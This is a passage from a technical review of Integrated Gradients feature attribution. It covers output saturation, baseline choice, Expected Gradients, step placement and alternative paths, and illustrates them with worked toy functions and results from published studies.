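A class's probability also depends on the other classes' logits. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a feature can raise a class's logit and still get a negative score for its probability. Suppose two classes have equal logits, and a feature adds 1 to the first and 3 to the second. The first class's probability then falls from 0.5 to 0.12. So someone who switches from the logit to the probability to reduce what the flat part adds to the scores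 may also change the sign of some scores.

### The case for calling it noise

Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, make it an axiom that a point on the path contributes nothing if the output isn't changing there. They reason that gradients can't have mattered to the decision if moving along the path didn't change the output. In the example above, this would remove both the 2.4 and the −2.4.

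*IG2* (2024) correctly points out that the slope of the output along the path depends on how well the gradient lines up with the path's direction, so a large gradient with a flat output must be almost perpendicular to the path. But it doesn't follow, as *IG2* concludes, that the path isn't moving the important features and that the scores will be incorrect. In the example, the gradient (3, −3) is exactly perpendicular to the path, yet both features matter a great deal. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to −2, and setting x₂ to 0 raises it from 1 to 4.

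The evidence from Kapishnikov and colleagues is stronger, because it concerns real image classifiers. For one photograph of a bird, the slope of the output was close to zero from α = 0.3 onward, while the gradients stayed large. Gradients pointing in irrelevant directions don't cancel over this long stretch, because gradients at different points on the path tend to be similar, so the same pixels keep accumulating scores. Kapishnikov and colleagues attribute the large gradients to images just off the path that get much higher or lower scores from the model. The model's output does depend on those small differences, but they may have little to do with why it recognized the bird.

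They also tested IG on closed loops that ran from a photograph through two other points and back. Averaged over all paths, including the reversed ones, the scores for such a loop are zero, so they counted any nonzero score as an error. Over 10,000 loops, IG's mean squared error was about four to five times that of their own method, which follows a different path. A linear term such as 3(x₁ − x₂) cancels exactly around a loop, so the nonzero scores come from the model's curvature. But a method that always returned zero would have had no error, and the test doesn't separate flat stretches from steep ones.

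"Noise" is a slightly misleading word for scores that accumulate so consistently. The scores also stay recognizably similar when the photograph is slightly altered. In the sensitivity results, Right IG changed by 0.67 to 0.91 times the norm of its scores in the worst of ten tries, while two unrelated sets of scores with the same norm would differ by about 1.41 times that norm.

### The case for keeping it

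The example function is the sum of two simpler models. IG gives each feature ½ for the capped term, and gives them 3 and −3 for the linear term. Few people would dispute the 3 and −3, since that term is linear. Linearity then requires scores of 3.5 and −2.5 for the sum. Left IG, stopped at α = 0.2, would include only a fifth of the linear term's scores, because the unrelated capped term reaches its cap there.

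Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, define a path as a function of the input and the baseline alone. IG therefore evaluates every model at the same points, which keeps it linear. Left IG isn't linear, because α* depends on F. Take

F(x₁, x₂) = 10 × min(1, 5x₁) + x₂

again from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The output reaches 90 percent of its change at α* ≈ 0.194, so Left IG gives x₂ a score of 0.194. If we delete the first term, α* moves to 0.9 and x₂ gets 0.9, although it adds exactly its own value to the output in both models. Comparisons between classes run into the same trouble. Each logit has its own α*, so the Left IG scores for the difference between two logits are generally not the difference between their Left IG scores.

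Walker and colleagues' axiom conflicts with linearity even more directly. The feature in the model x₁ has a score of 1, and the feature in the model −x₂ has a score of −1. Linearity requires their sum, x₁ − x₂, to keep these scores, but the sum is flat along the whole path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the axiom requires both scores to be 0.

Linearity requires only that the weights along the path be the same for every model, so some parts of the path can count more than others. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) studies fixed weights that grow along the path, such as α itself. The resulting scores are linear but no longer complete. For the first example, they are 1.55 and −1.45, which add up to 0.1 instead of 1. These weights give less weight to the early part of the path, the opposite of what Left IG does.

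The defence of the flat part is convincing for the example function because IG's scores of 3.5 for x₁ and −2.5 for x₂ are fairly close to the effects of removing each feature. Removing x₁ lowers the output by 3, and removing x₂ raises it by 3. The early part alone gives scores of 1.1 and −0.1, which would suggest that x₂ hardly matters. For a real network, the defence works only if the scores from the flat part also predict what happens when someone changes the pixels.

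### Whether ablation can settle it

Miglani and colleagues' pixel test, which resembles that experiment, favoured Left IG, but they removed pixels by setting them to zero, which is also IG's baseline. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 by how quickly the output falls as the top pixels are replaced, and the ranking changed sharply with the replacement value. The ranking was similarly unstable for a vision transformer. They also prove that, for a linear model, IG is optimal on this test when pixels are set to zero, and the plain gradient is optimal when random noise is added to them instead.

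This bias doesn't directly explain Left IG's lead, because Left, Right and full IG all share the zero baseline. On a linear model with a rising output, Left IG is 0.9 times full IG, so the two rank the pixels identically. But a subtler bias is possible, because setting more pixels to zero moves the picture closer to the baseline, where the early gradients come from. Those gradients may predict the test results better for that reason alone.

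Walker and colleagues' results partly address this concern. They compared the methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-101, ResNet-152 and ResNeXt, using 50 steps and a black baseline for IG and Left IG. One of their four tests replaced pixels with black, while the other three started from a blurred photograph and restored the top pixels first. Left IG beat full IG in all twelve combinations of test and network. For ResNet-101, switching from full IG to Left IG raised the score from 0.498 to 0.535 on one of the blur tests and lowered it from 0.181 to 0.148 on the black test, where lower is better. So Left IG's advantage doesn't depend on filling with zeros, at least for these convolutional networks.

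A ranking test still can't settle the dispute, because it ignores the size of the scores. In the example function, the scores 3.5 and −2.5 put x₁ first, and so do the early part's scores of 1.1 and −0.1, so the test would rate the two pairs as equally good. Only a test that compares the scores with the actual changes in output would show that the early part misses the effect of x₂.

### Tests on newer models

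Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, removed random subsets of pixels from 1,000 ImageNet photographs and checked whether the sum of the removed pixels' scores predicted the change in the logit. For a ResNet-50, the correlation was 0.020 for IG and no better than zero for plain gradients. This weakens the defence of the flat part, since the example function's scores would do very well on the same test. But they tested only the whole integral, so the low correlation could come just as much from the early part.

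Cai and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring pixels in each picture and retrained the model's final layer on the altered pictures before measuring its accuracy, so that the model wasn't tested on a kind of picture it had never seen. IG did well on three small image classifiers, but on Swin-T, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, it did almost the same as random scores. Cai and colleagues suggest two possible causes. One is a long flat stretch whose gradients dominate the integral, which would fit with the gradient times the input doing about as badly. The other is cancellation between features, as in (x₁ − x₂)². Both gradients of this function are 0 along the whole path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so IG gives both features a score of 0 even though the function depends on them.

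Adding random noise to the points on the path greatly improved IG on Swin-T. Cai and colleagues think the noise helps by revealing interactions like the one in (x₁ − x₂)². Their example doesn't support that explanation, because the noisy gradients there average out to 0 and so do the scores. More likely, the noise smooths out gradients that vary sharply from one point to the next. If so, the problem is the irregular gradients, and the flat part can stay in the integral.

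For language models, the problem may instead lie at the start of the path, near the baseline. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that with a baseline of zeros, the gradients are large at low α, where the inputs are unlike anything the model has seen in training, and that they dominate the integral. In its example, IG gave so much weight to the early tokens of the text that it obscured the decisive one, "Columbia". Left IG would keep this low-α part of the path. Murphy and Shrestha found a similar problem with simple functions of two variables, where a bump far from the input changed IG's scores substantially when it lay on the straight path.

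None of these newer tests splits the integral at α*, so nobody has shown that the flat part contributes more to the scores than the rising part in a current transformer, as it did in the convolutional networks of 2020. Anyone who runs IG can check this for their own model with almost no extra computation by keeping a separate sum of gradients for each part. With 200 evenly spaced steps and α* = 0.28, the first 56 gradients give Left IG and the other 144 give Right IG. Miglani and colleagues recommend comparing these split scores with the usual ones and plotting the output and the gradients along the path. If the two parts highlight different features, choosing between them changes the explanation far more than going from 200 steps to 2,000 would.

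## Telling the effect of the baseline from the effect of the steps

The scores for a photograph can settle by 200 steps and still change all over the picture when the user swaps the black baseline for a grey one. The scores level off because Integrated Gradients approximates an integral, and adding steps brings the approximation closer to the integral's value, which depends on the baseline.

The scores level off because the sum converges to an integral as the number of steps grows, and this doesn't depend on a particular baseline. The value they level off at is the integral itself, which depends on the model, the baseline, the path and the output chosen as F, but not on the number of steps. The number of steps needed to reach the plateau depends on the summation rule and the integrand. It therefore also depends on the baseline, which determines the inputs along the path. The gradients change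 fastest at different places on a path from a black image than on a path from a blurred one.

### One input and three baselines

The function F = min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) illustrates all of this and can be checked by hand. If x₁ is the number of bicycle frames in a workshop and x₂ is the number of pairs of wheels, F is the number of complete bicycles the workshop can build, which is one.

With an empty workshop, (0, 0), as the baseline, frames are scarcer than wheels along the whole path. Frames score 1 and wheels score 0, as in the first section, and a single step gives these scores exactly.

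Another possible baseline is a workshop with two frames and no wheels, (2, 0), which can't build any bicycles either. The points on the path are then (2 − α, 3α). Wheel pairs are scarcer than frames up to α = 0.5, and frames are scarcer after that, so each gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half. The number of frames falls by 1 and the number of wheel pairs rises by 3, so the exact scores are −1 × ½ = −0.5 for frames and 3 × ½ = 1.5 for wheel pairs.

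| Steps (right sum) | Scores from (0, 0) | Scores from (2, 0) | Total from (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | −1 and 0 | −1 |
| 11 | 1 and 0 | −0.545 and 1.364 | 0.818 |
| 101 | 1 and 0 | −0.505 and 1.485 | 0.980 |
| Exact | 1 and 0 | −0.5 and 1.5 | 1 |

For an odd number of steps, the total from (2, 0) is 1 − 2/m, so it is off by 2/11 at 11 steps and by 2/101 at 101. (An even number puts a point on the kink, where the result depends on how the software handles ties.) If a 5 percent error is acceptable, changing the baseline therefore moved the start of the plateau from 1 step to about 40. It also moved each score by 1.5, and adding steps cannot remove that difference.

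A third baseline, (1, 0), reverses the scores from the first. The workshop already has its one frame and only wheels are added, so the exact scores are 0 for the frames and 1 for the wheels. In general, a baseline of (a, 0) gives the wheels a score of 3a/(2 + a) and the frames the rest.

Sundararajan and colleagues advised developers in 2017 to check that the model's output at the baseline is near zero. All of these baselines pass that check, because the output at each one is 0.

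### What each baseline treats as absent

Sarpong and Commey describe the baseline as the answer to "Compared to what?" and point out that it encodes what counts as the absence of a feature. The usual choices encode quite different things:

| Baseline | What it treats as absence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | No light | Black parts of the object get no score |
| Grey or average image | An average colour | Parts of that colour get no score |
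| Blurred copy of the input | No fine detail | Smooth areas barely change, so edges get most of the credit |
| Random noise | No structure | Some pixels match by chance, and each draw gives different scores |
| Zero embedding | No word vector | It may be unlike anything the model saw in training |
| Mask token | A hidden word | Some models, such as GPT, don't have one |
| Padding token | Empty space in the text | The model's output may be far from neutral |
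| Mean embedding | The average of the vocabulary | It may lie far from any real word |
| Maximum entropy | No preference between classes | Many different inputs qualify |

The zero scores in the first two rows arise because IG multiplies each averaged gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. A feature that equals its baseline value therefore gets exactly 0, however strongly the model depends on it. With baseline (1, 0), the frames score 0 even though their gradient is 1 over two-thirds of the path. More steps can't help, because they only make the averaged gradient more accurate. The completeness check doesn't reveal the problem either, since the remaining features' scores account for the whole change.

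In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) give the example of a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of zeros, a patient whose blood sugar is 0 gets a score of 0 for it, although such a level would be fatal. They also point out that ignoring features at their baseline value is part of a baseline's purpose, since a missing feature shouldn't get a high score. This becomes a problem when the value used to represent "missing" is also a meaningful measurement.

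### Comparisons on images

Sturmfels and colleagues published an early comparison of image baselines, using Inception V4, a convolutional network. Besides blurring and noise, they tried a maximum-distance baseline, which sets each pixel to the valid colour farthest from its own. This avoids blindness to pixels that match the baseline, but the baseline contains a lot of information about the original image, so it is hard to treat it as an absence of information. They also used other photographs from the training data as baselines and averaged the scores.

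One study tested several baselines on 1,000 correctly classified photographs by replacing the highest-scoring pixels with either an average or a blurred value and measuring how far the logit fell. Training photographs and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also replaced pixels by blurring them, as expected if the test favours baselines that resemble the replacement pixels. In another test, which removed a box around the centre of the scores, every baseline did only slightly better than random scores, and the study did not name a best baseline.

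All the methods in this comparison used 500 samples. With a black baseline, all 500 are points on a single path, but with noise or training photographs they have to cover both the path and the range of possible baselines. Sturmfels and colleagues observed that the averaged scores converge more slowly, and suggested varying the number of samples as well as the baseline in future work. Their ranking therefore reflects both the height of each method's plateau and how close the method had come to it. Since the averaged baselines did well despite converging more slowly, I doubt that poor convergence explains their lead.

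They also warn against choosing a baseline by how plausible the attribution scores look. They trained a network on images of handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner gave away the answer. A simple edge detector produced a more plausible picture than the attribution scores did, but the scores correctly highlighted the corner.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject the advice to look for a baseline with a near-zero output. Their main example is DETR, a network that draws boxes around objects. It returns box coordinates even for a completely black picture, so there is no obvious input at which all its outputs are zero. They conclude that the user should choose the baseline from the inputs alone, that any picture can serve, and that the scores then explain the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline.

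Cui and Fan used a black baseline in all their experiments, so the results can't show how much the baseline matters, but they do show that convergence depends on where in the network the features are. On 1,194 photographs they ran 256 steps, and then 2,000 for any case with a relative error above 50 percent. When they attributed DETR's class probability to the features leaving the network's first part, a ResNet, the reported error was 0.271. For features from the later encoder, it was 0.029. Their explanation is that less nonlinear computation remains between the later features and the output. In VGG, with 5,000 photographs and 256 steps, the error fell from 0.184 at the first stage to 0.078 at the fourth, but rose to 0.134 at the fifth.

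They also propose judging explanations by the completeness error rather than by removing pixels. The bicycle workshop is a counterexample, because the exact scores from the baselines (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) all have a completeness error of zero but differ in almost every other way.

### Comparisons on text

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* varied both the baseline (zeros, mask tokens, padding tokens or the mean embedding) and the number of steps (50 to 1,000), and settled on 300 steps. The study used BERTAgent, a version of RoBERTa that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. About 4,700 texts came from four collections.

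With 300 steps, the baselines did about equally well on tests that remove or keep the highest-scoring words, except for the mask token, which was consistently the worst by a small but statistically significant margin. Using more than 50 steps hardly changed these results. However, the mask token had the smallest completeness error, followed closely by zeros, while padding and the mean embedding had the largest.

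So the baseline with the most accurate total gave the least useful ranking of the words. This can happen because the completeness error measures how well the sum approximates the integral from a given baseline. It doesn't measure whether that baseline was a good choice. The errors also aren't strictly comparable between baselines, because the study divides each one by the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, and that difference changes with the baseline.

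Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, recommend the mask token because the model's output there is closer to zero. They measured the output for baselines of different lengths:

| Baseline | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

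For a single token, the two baselines give nearly the same value, and at ten tokens neither value is near zero. Some of the values exceed 1, so they can't be probabilities. If they are logits, a value near zero doesn't make the baseline neutral, because the prediction depends on how one class's logit compares with the other's.

The new method did better than an older one on nearly all of the tests, but the older one used padding tokens as its baseline and followed a different path, so these results don't show how much the baseline contributed. The new method's median completeness errors were also between 15 and 31 percent, too large to treat its scores as converged.

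In one of Bastings and colleagues' tests with planted shortcuts on BERT, the mask token did far better as a baseline than zeros or padding, but it came last in the BERTAgent study. The two studies used different models, outputs and tests, and I would not carry a ranking of baselines over from one model to another.

### Averaging over many baselines

If no single baseline is convincing, one can average over many. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced Expected Gradients for this purpose. The score of feature i is

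EGᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

where each draw picks a baseline x′ at random, usually from the training data, and a path position α at random between 0 and 1. The exact scores add up to the output at the input minus the average output over the baselines.

Expected Gradients beat ordinary IG in 17 of 18 tests on synthetic data, mostly by a few percent or less. Erion and colleagues report a p-value of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵, but they calculated it as if the tests were independent, when all of them are variations on masking features in similar data.

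Expected Gradients has two sources of error, the choice of baselines and the choice of path positions, and a fixed budget has to cover both. Suppose there are R baselines with m random positions on each path, so that B = R × m gradients are available. Write σ_b² for the variance of the exact scores from one baseline to another, and σ_w² for the average variance of a single gradient's estimate along a path. The variance of the result is

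σ_b²/R + σ_w²/(Rm) = (mσ_b² + σ_w²)/B

For a fixed B this only grows with m, so one position per baseline is best. In the bicycle workshop, let the baseline be (a, 0) with a drawn evenly between 0 and 2 (fractions of a frame are allowed). The exact average score of the wheels is 0.92. A budget of 1,000 gradients gives:

| Positions per baseline | Baselines | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.044 |
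| 10 | 100 | 0.059 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.103 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.299 |

Here σ_b² is about 0.18 and σ_w² about 1.74. With one position per baseline, about nine-tenths of the variance comes from the positions. At ten positions per baseline, the two sources contribute about equally, and beyond that the baselines contribute more. Someone with 20 baselines and 50 positions on each therefore gains little by adding steps. Using ten times as many positions reduces the error from 0.103 to 0.095, while using ten times as many baselines reduces it to 0.032.

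The rule of one position per baseline holds only if the positions are independent. Evenly spaced positions with a random shift cover each path better, and in this example, using three of them on each of 333 baselines gives an error of 0.032 for practically the same budget. *Causal Integrated Gradients* gives another exception. In ordinary Expected Gradients, the rate at which each feature changes along the path is known exactly, so a single point is enough for an unbiased estimate. The causal method also needs the rate for the part of each feature that its causes don't explain. That rate generally isn't constant, so the method estimates it from neighbouring points, and the paper therefore recommends using more of the budget for points per baseline.

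Averaging over baselines takes no more computation than ordinary IG if the baselines all lie on the line between the original baseline and the input, as they do in the method of Kamalov and colleagues. All the paths then overlap, so the average reduces to a single weighted integral, which an ordinary sum can approximate without random draws.

Random draws also suit training, where the errors average out over many batches. Erion and colleagues report that one draw per training example was enough to steer a model's attributions, though Hesse and colleagues needed about 32 for a medical task. When explaining a single prediction, however, one cannot check completeness separately for each baseline if each has only one position. Achara and colleagues switched from Expected Gradients to separate integrals after its totals failed to meet the limit they had set.

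Averaging over baselines still requires choosing a distribution of them. If a runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 2, the average score of the wheels falls from 0.92 to 0.57. Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether choosing a distribution instead of a baseline only postpones the problem, and I think it mostly does. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) criticizes Expected Gradients for counting every baseline equally, even those irrelevant to the input, and proposes weights that depend on the input. Those weights must also be chosen, and the paper notes that no rigorous theory defines an optimal baseline.

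### Crossing steps and baselines

To find out whether the steps or the baseline matter more for a particular model, compute the scores for several step counts with each of several baselines, keeping the summation rule the same. Then compare two spreads for each feature. The step spread is how much its score changes between the last two or three step counts, with the baseline held fixed. The baseline spread is how much the score differs between baselines at the largest step count. For the wheels in the workshop, the right sum gives:

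| Baseline | 11 steps | 101 steps | 1,001 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.818 | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| (2, 0) | 1.364 | 1.485 | 1.499 |

No score changes by more than 0.018 between 101 and 1,001 steps, while the score differs by 1.499 between baselines, over 80 times as much. More steps would help here only if the user has already chosen a baseline and needs a very accurate score for it. If the two differences were about equal, the user would need to add steps before comparing the baselines.

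Comparing the two effects feature by feature is better than using a single number for the whole input, because the answer can differ between features. Two useful summaries are the share of features whose baseline spread is at least ten times their step spread, and the share whose score has the same sign for every baseline. The frames fail the second check because their exact scores are 1, 0 and −0.5.

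One baseline may converge much more slowly than the others, as a zero embedding can when it feeds straight into a LayerNorm, so the step spread needs to be checked separately for each baseline. Baselines with different outputs also make the scores add up to different totals, which accounts for some of the baseline spread. Printing each total next to the scores shows how much the totals differ. Dividing the scores by the total is risky because the total may be close to zero. Noise baselines need several draws of the same kind of noise, because random variation between draws would otherwise look like an effect of the baseline.

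The test takes little enough compute to run on a sample of inputs. The trapezoid rule can reuse its old points each time the number of intervals doubles, so going from 50 to 400 intervals for each of four baselines takes 1,604 gradients per input in total.

Published studies usually vary either the baseline or the number of steps and hold the other fixed. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), for example, compares a baseline of zeros with one of random noise on recordings of brain activity, always using 100 steps. The noise keeps the average and variance of real recordings but destroys their patterns over time. Such a comparison can measure how much the explanations differ, but not how much of the difference is quadrature error.

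*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* contains enough numbers for a rough comparison of the effects of the baseline and the steps. It scores explanations of a ResNet-18 by adding and deleting the top pixels, and higher scores are better. On ImageNet, the gradient times the input, which is IG with one step and a zero baseline, scored 0.104, and IG with 200 steps scored 0.159. In a separate test on 500 photographs, 200-step IG scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with an average-colour image and 0.304 with a blurred copy.

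Going from 1 step to 200 added about 0.055, while changing the baseline from zero to blurred added 0.147. The first figure is the largest gain to expect from adding steps, since it starts from a single step, which nobody would seriously use. The baseline therefore clearly mattered more by this measure. It is harder to say how much of the baseline's gain is real, because tests that replace pixels can favour particular baselines.

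### One right baseline, or part of the question

Some researchers want a rule that picks the baseline. In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) argue that a neutral input is by definition one where the model has no preference between the classes, so the baseline has to lie on the decision boundary. Their algorithm samples points on the boundary and selects one for each input. They care especially about the sign of a score. If a model separates Alzheimer's patients from healthy people by the volume of a brain region, a doctor wants to know whether a larger volume pushes the prediction towards healthy or diseased, and an arbitrary baseline can make the sign hard to read. I think the best argument for a fixed rule is that it stops people from trying baselines until they like the picture.

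A boundary contains infinitely many points, which makes it difficult to choose one as the baseline. The workshop has the same problem with its zero-output baselines. The one nearest to the input, (0, 3), gives all the credit to the frames, while (1, 0) gives it all to the wheels. Requiring a neutral baseline narrows the choice, but picking one takes a second criterion, which needs its own justification. Morasso and colleagues have tested their criterion only on synthetic data.

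Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, define neutrality by the output alone. Their reference is the prediction with maximum entropy, which gives every class the same probability. The algorithm starts at the input and changes it step by step until the prediction comes close to that reference, so the user doesn't have to choose a neutral picture. But many pictures could produce an even prediction, and which one the algorithm reaches depends on how it changes the input. The scores add up to the difference in output between the input and that final picture, whether or not the final picture's prediction is even. Martino and Tschiatschek note that the reference could instead favour a chosen alternative class, or a tie between two classes, for someone who wants that contrast.

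That remark is close to the opposing view that the baseline is part of the question. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage because it "states the question being asked". The usual baseline in that field is the average state of the system, which the paper warns can mislead if that state never occurs.

In some applications, the question to answer is obvious. Mei and Lin compare two runs of a bank's loss forecast to explain why it changed, so the baseline is the inputs to the first run. Averaging over a wider set of plausible runs would instead explain the difference between the second forecast and an average forecast.

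I find this view more convincing, mainly because of the workshop example. "Why can we build a bicycle now, when the workshop was empty before?" and "Why can we build one now, when we had only a frame before?" are different questions, so I would expect different answers. Giving all the credit to the frames is defensible for the first question, and giving it all to the wheels is plainly right for the second. The view helps less with a photograph of a dog, where nobody has a particular alternative in mind. In that case, I would show the scores for two or three baselines and rely only on the features that score high with all of them.

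## Placing the steps elsewhere or changing the path

Methods that improve on Integrated Gradients fall into two groups. The first group keeps the straight path and the integrand but places the points so that the sum approximates the integral with fewer gradients. The second group changes the path or the integrand, so the scores converge to different values. Only the first group can make up for too few steps. Methods in the second group may give a more useful explanation, but they have their own quadrature error and sometimes need more steps than IG.

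It is easy to tell whether a new method only moves the steps or changes the path by running it and ordinary IG with several thousand steps each. If both approximate the same integral, their scores agree and the new method's advantage disappears.

### Points where the gradient changes fastest

RiemannOpt, the method in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, belongs to the first kind. It starts from the error of a left sum with unequal intervals. Within an interval of width hₖ that starts at αₖ, the sum holds the integrand g at its starting value, while the true g drifts away at a rate of about g′(αₖ). The missed area is roughly a triangle, so the total error is at most about

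½ × Σ |g′(αₖ)| × hₖ²

Because the widths are squared, the bound is smaller when the intervals are short where the gradient changes quickly and long where it doesn't. It is smallest when the density of points is proportional to the square root of |g′|. For example, if the gradient changes 100 times as fast in the first tenth of the path as in the rest, the points should be 10 times as dense there, which cuts the bound to a third of its value for even spacing.

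To estimate |g′|, RiemannOpt takes 200 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and computes the integrand at 128 evenly spaced points for each. It divides the difference between neighbouring values by the distance between their points to get a rate of change for every pixel. It then averages the absolute rates over pixels and photographs and draws a curve through the averages. Powell's method, a search procedure that needs no derivatives, is used to find the m positions with the smallest bound. This takes about as much computation as explaining the 200 photographs, and the same positions can then be reused for every other photograph given to that model.

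For InceptionV3, the gradient changed fastest near α = 0.1, where the darkened photograph becomes recognizable. Curves for individual photographs had similar shapes, which is the justification for sharing one set of points. A test on about 40,000 photographs gave these relative completeness errors (the last column interpolates between the even-step results):

| Steps | Even spacing | Optimized spacing | Even steps needed for the same error |
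|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.708 | 0.404 | about 29 |
| 32 | 0.374 | 0.223 | about 50 |
| 64 | 0.166 | 0.123 | about 80 |
| 128 | 0.066 | 0.065 | about 129 |

At 16 steps, the better spacing helps almost as much as doubling the number of steps, but by 128 steps it has almost no benefit. The absolute gap has to close because both sums approach the same integral. However, the bound implies that optimized spacing should keep the same proportional advantage at every m, and that advantage shrank from 43 percent to under 2 percent.

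A likely reason is that the bound adds up absolute errors, while real errors have signs and can cancel. With even spacing, the errors of a left sum add up to about (g(0) − g(1))/(2m), because rises and falls of g along the path offset each other. Uneven spacing breaks this cancellation, since a rise in a finely sampled stretch no longer offsets a fall in a coarse one. Consistent with this explanation, the error fell 2.5-fold from 64 to 128 steps with even spacing, faster than the usual 1/m rate, and 1.9-fold with optimized spacing.

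So RiemannOpt is useful for someone who can compute only 16 or 32 gradients per photograph, though the total is still off by 20 to 40 percent. At 128 steps, neither spacing meets the usual 5 percent limit. The test measured only the total, where errors in different pixels can cancel, so the optimized points might still improve individual pixels' scores at 128 steps.

### Steps where the output changes

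A simpler scheme places the steps using only the model's output. In *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023) cut the path into a few equal intervals and compute the class probability at each boundary. They give each interval a share of the steps proportional to the square root of the change in probability across it, and space those steps evenly within the interval. They first tried shares proportional to the change itself, but that left almost no steps for intervals where the probability barely changed.

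On InceptionV3, this scheme reached a completeness error of 0.02 with 2.7 times fewer steps than even spacing, and an error of 0.005 with 3.6 times fewer. The extra forward passes added 0.2 to 3.2 percent to the running time. With more than eight intervals, the error rose again because some intervals got too few steps. Unlike RiemannOpt, the scheme adapts to each photograph, which may be why it saved more steps when the allowed error was smaller.

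The weakness is that the output can be flat while individual gradients are changing. Take

F(x₁, x₂) = min(1, 2.5(x₁ + x₂)) + x₁³ − x₂³

from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Along the path the cubes cancel, so the output rises to 1 by α = 0.2 and then stays there. With 40 steps, four intervals and at least one step in each, the scheme puts 37 steps into the first interval and one into each of the others. Using right sums:

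| Placement of 40 steps | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1.475 | −0.600 | 0.875 |
| By output change | 1.866 | −0.886 | 0.980 |
| Exact | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The completeness error falls from 0.125 to 0.02, while the error in the score of x₁ grows from 0.025 to 0.366. Bhat and Raychowdhury measured only the completeness error, so they have shown a speed-up for the total but not for the individual scores. This is a serious gap because the flat part of the path often contributes much of the scores in image classifiers. RiemannOpt is safer for individual scores because it averages the changes in each pixel's own gradient.

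Walker and colleagues also place steps in proportion to the growth of the logit. With plain IG on ResNet-101, this raised the insertion score (explained below) from 0.513 to 0.532. Their printed algorithm divides by the number of samples in each interval, so the flat part keeps the same share of the integral. Their suggestion that the sum captures fewer gradients from the flat part would hold only if every gradient had equal weight. The weights are worth checking in any implementation of such a scheme, because unevenly spaced points with equal weights converge to a different integral. An interval that gets no steps also drops out of the sum.

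Classical adaptive quadrature would avoid guessing from the output where to place the steps. It estimates the integral over each interval twice, once with few points and once with more, and subdivides only the intervals where the two estimates disagree. None of these papers tests it on IG. It would need a rule for combining the disagreements across thousands of features, and each round of subdivision depends on the results of the previous one, which makes batching harder.

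The closest evidence concerns fixed rules. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) compares sums with exact IG scores for Gaussian processes, which are smooth statistical models. For the alcohol content in a data set of wines, the trapezoid rule and Simpson's rule converged much faster than the right sum. On a smooth model, changing the rule may therefore bring most of the improvement that better placement of the steps could.

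### What a different path can change

IG's formula extends to any path γ(α) from the baseline to the input:

score of feature i = ∫₀¹ [∂F(γ(α)) / ∂xᵢ] × γᵢ′(α) dα

On the straight line, γᵢ′ is the constant xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which gives IG. On any other path, the scores still add up to the output difference, because the chain rule applies in the same way. Kavak and Wachinger (2026) point out in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* that bending a path between fixed endpoints is therefore zero-sum, meaning that whatever one feature gains, others lose.

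The choice of path affects the scores only when features interact, meaning the model can't be written as a sum of separate functions of each feature. For F = x₁x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the straight line gives each feature a score of ½. Raising x₁ first and then x₂ gives x₁ a score of 0, because its gradient is 0 while x₂ is 0, and gives x₂ a score of 1. Both results are exact for their paths, so adding steps won't make them agree.

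### Guided IG

Kapishnikov and colleagues designed Guided IG to avoid the large, irrelevant gradients that they blamed for the speckles around the house finch. Ideally the path would minimize

Σ ∫₀¹ |[∂F(γ(α)) / ∂xᵢ] × γᵢ′(α)| dα, summed over all features i

Finding that path would require knowing the model's output everywhere, so the algorithm is greedy. At each step it looks at the pixels that haven't yet reached their final values, picks the 10 percent with the smallest absolute gradients, and moves only those towards the photograph.

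The function from the discussion of output saturation, F = min(1, 2.5(x₁ + x₂)) + 3(x₁ − x₂), shows the effect. At the baseline the gradients are 5.5 and −0.5, so Guided IG moves x₂ first. When x₂ reaches 0.4, its score is −0.2 and the first term has hit its cap. From there the gradients are 3 and −3, regardless of the order in which the inputs move. The final scores are 3 and −2, compared with IG's 3.5 and −2.5. The large opposite scores from the flat part remain because they come from 3(x₁ − x₂), which has no interactions between inputs and therefore contributes the same amount to each score on every path.

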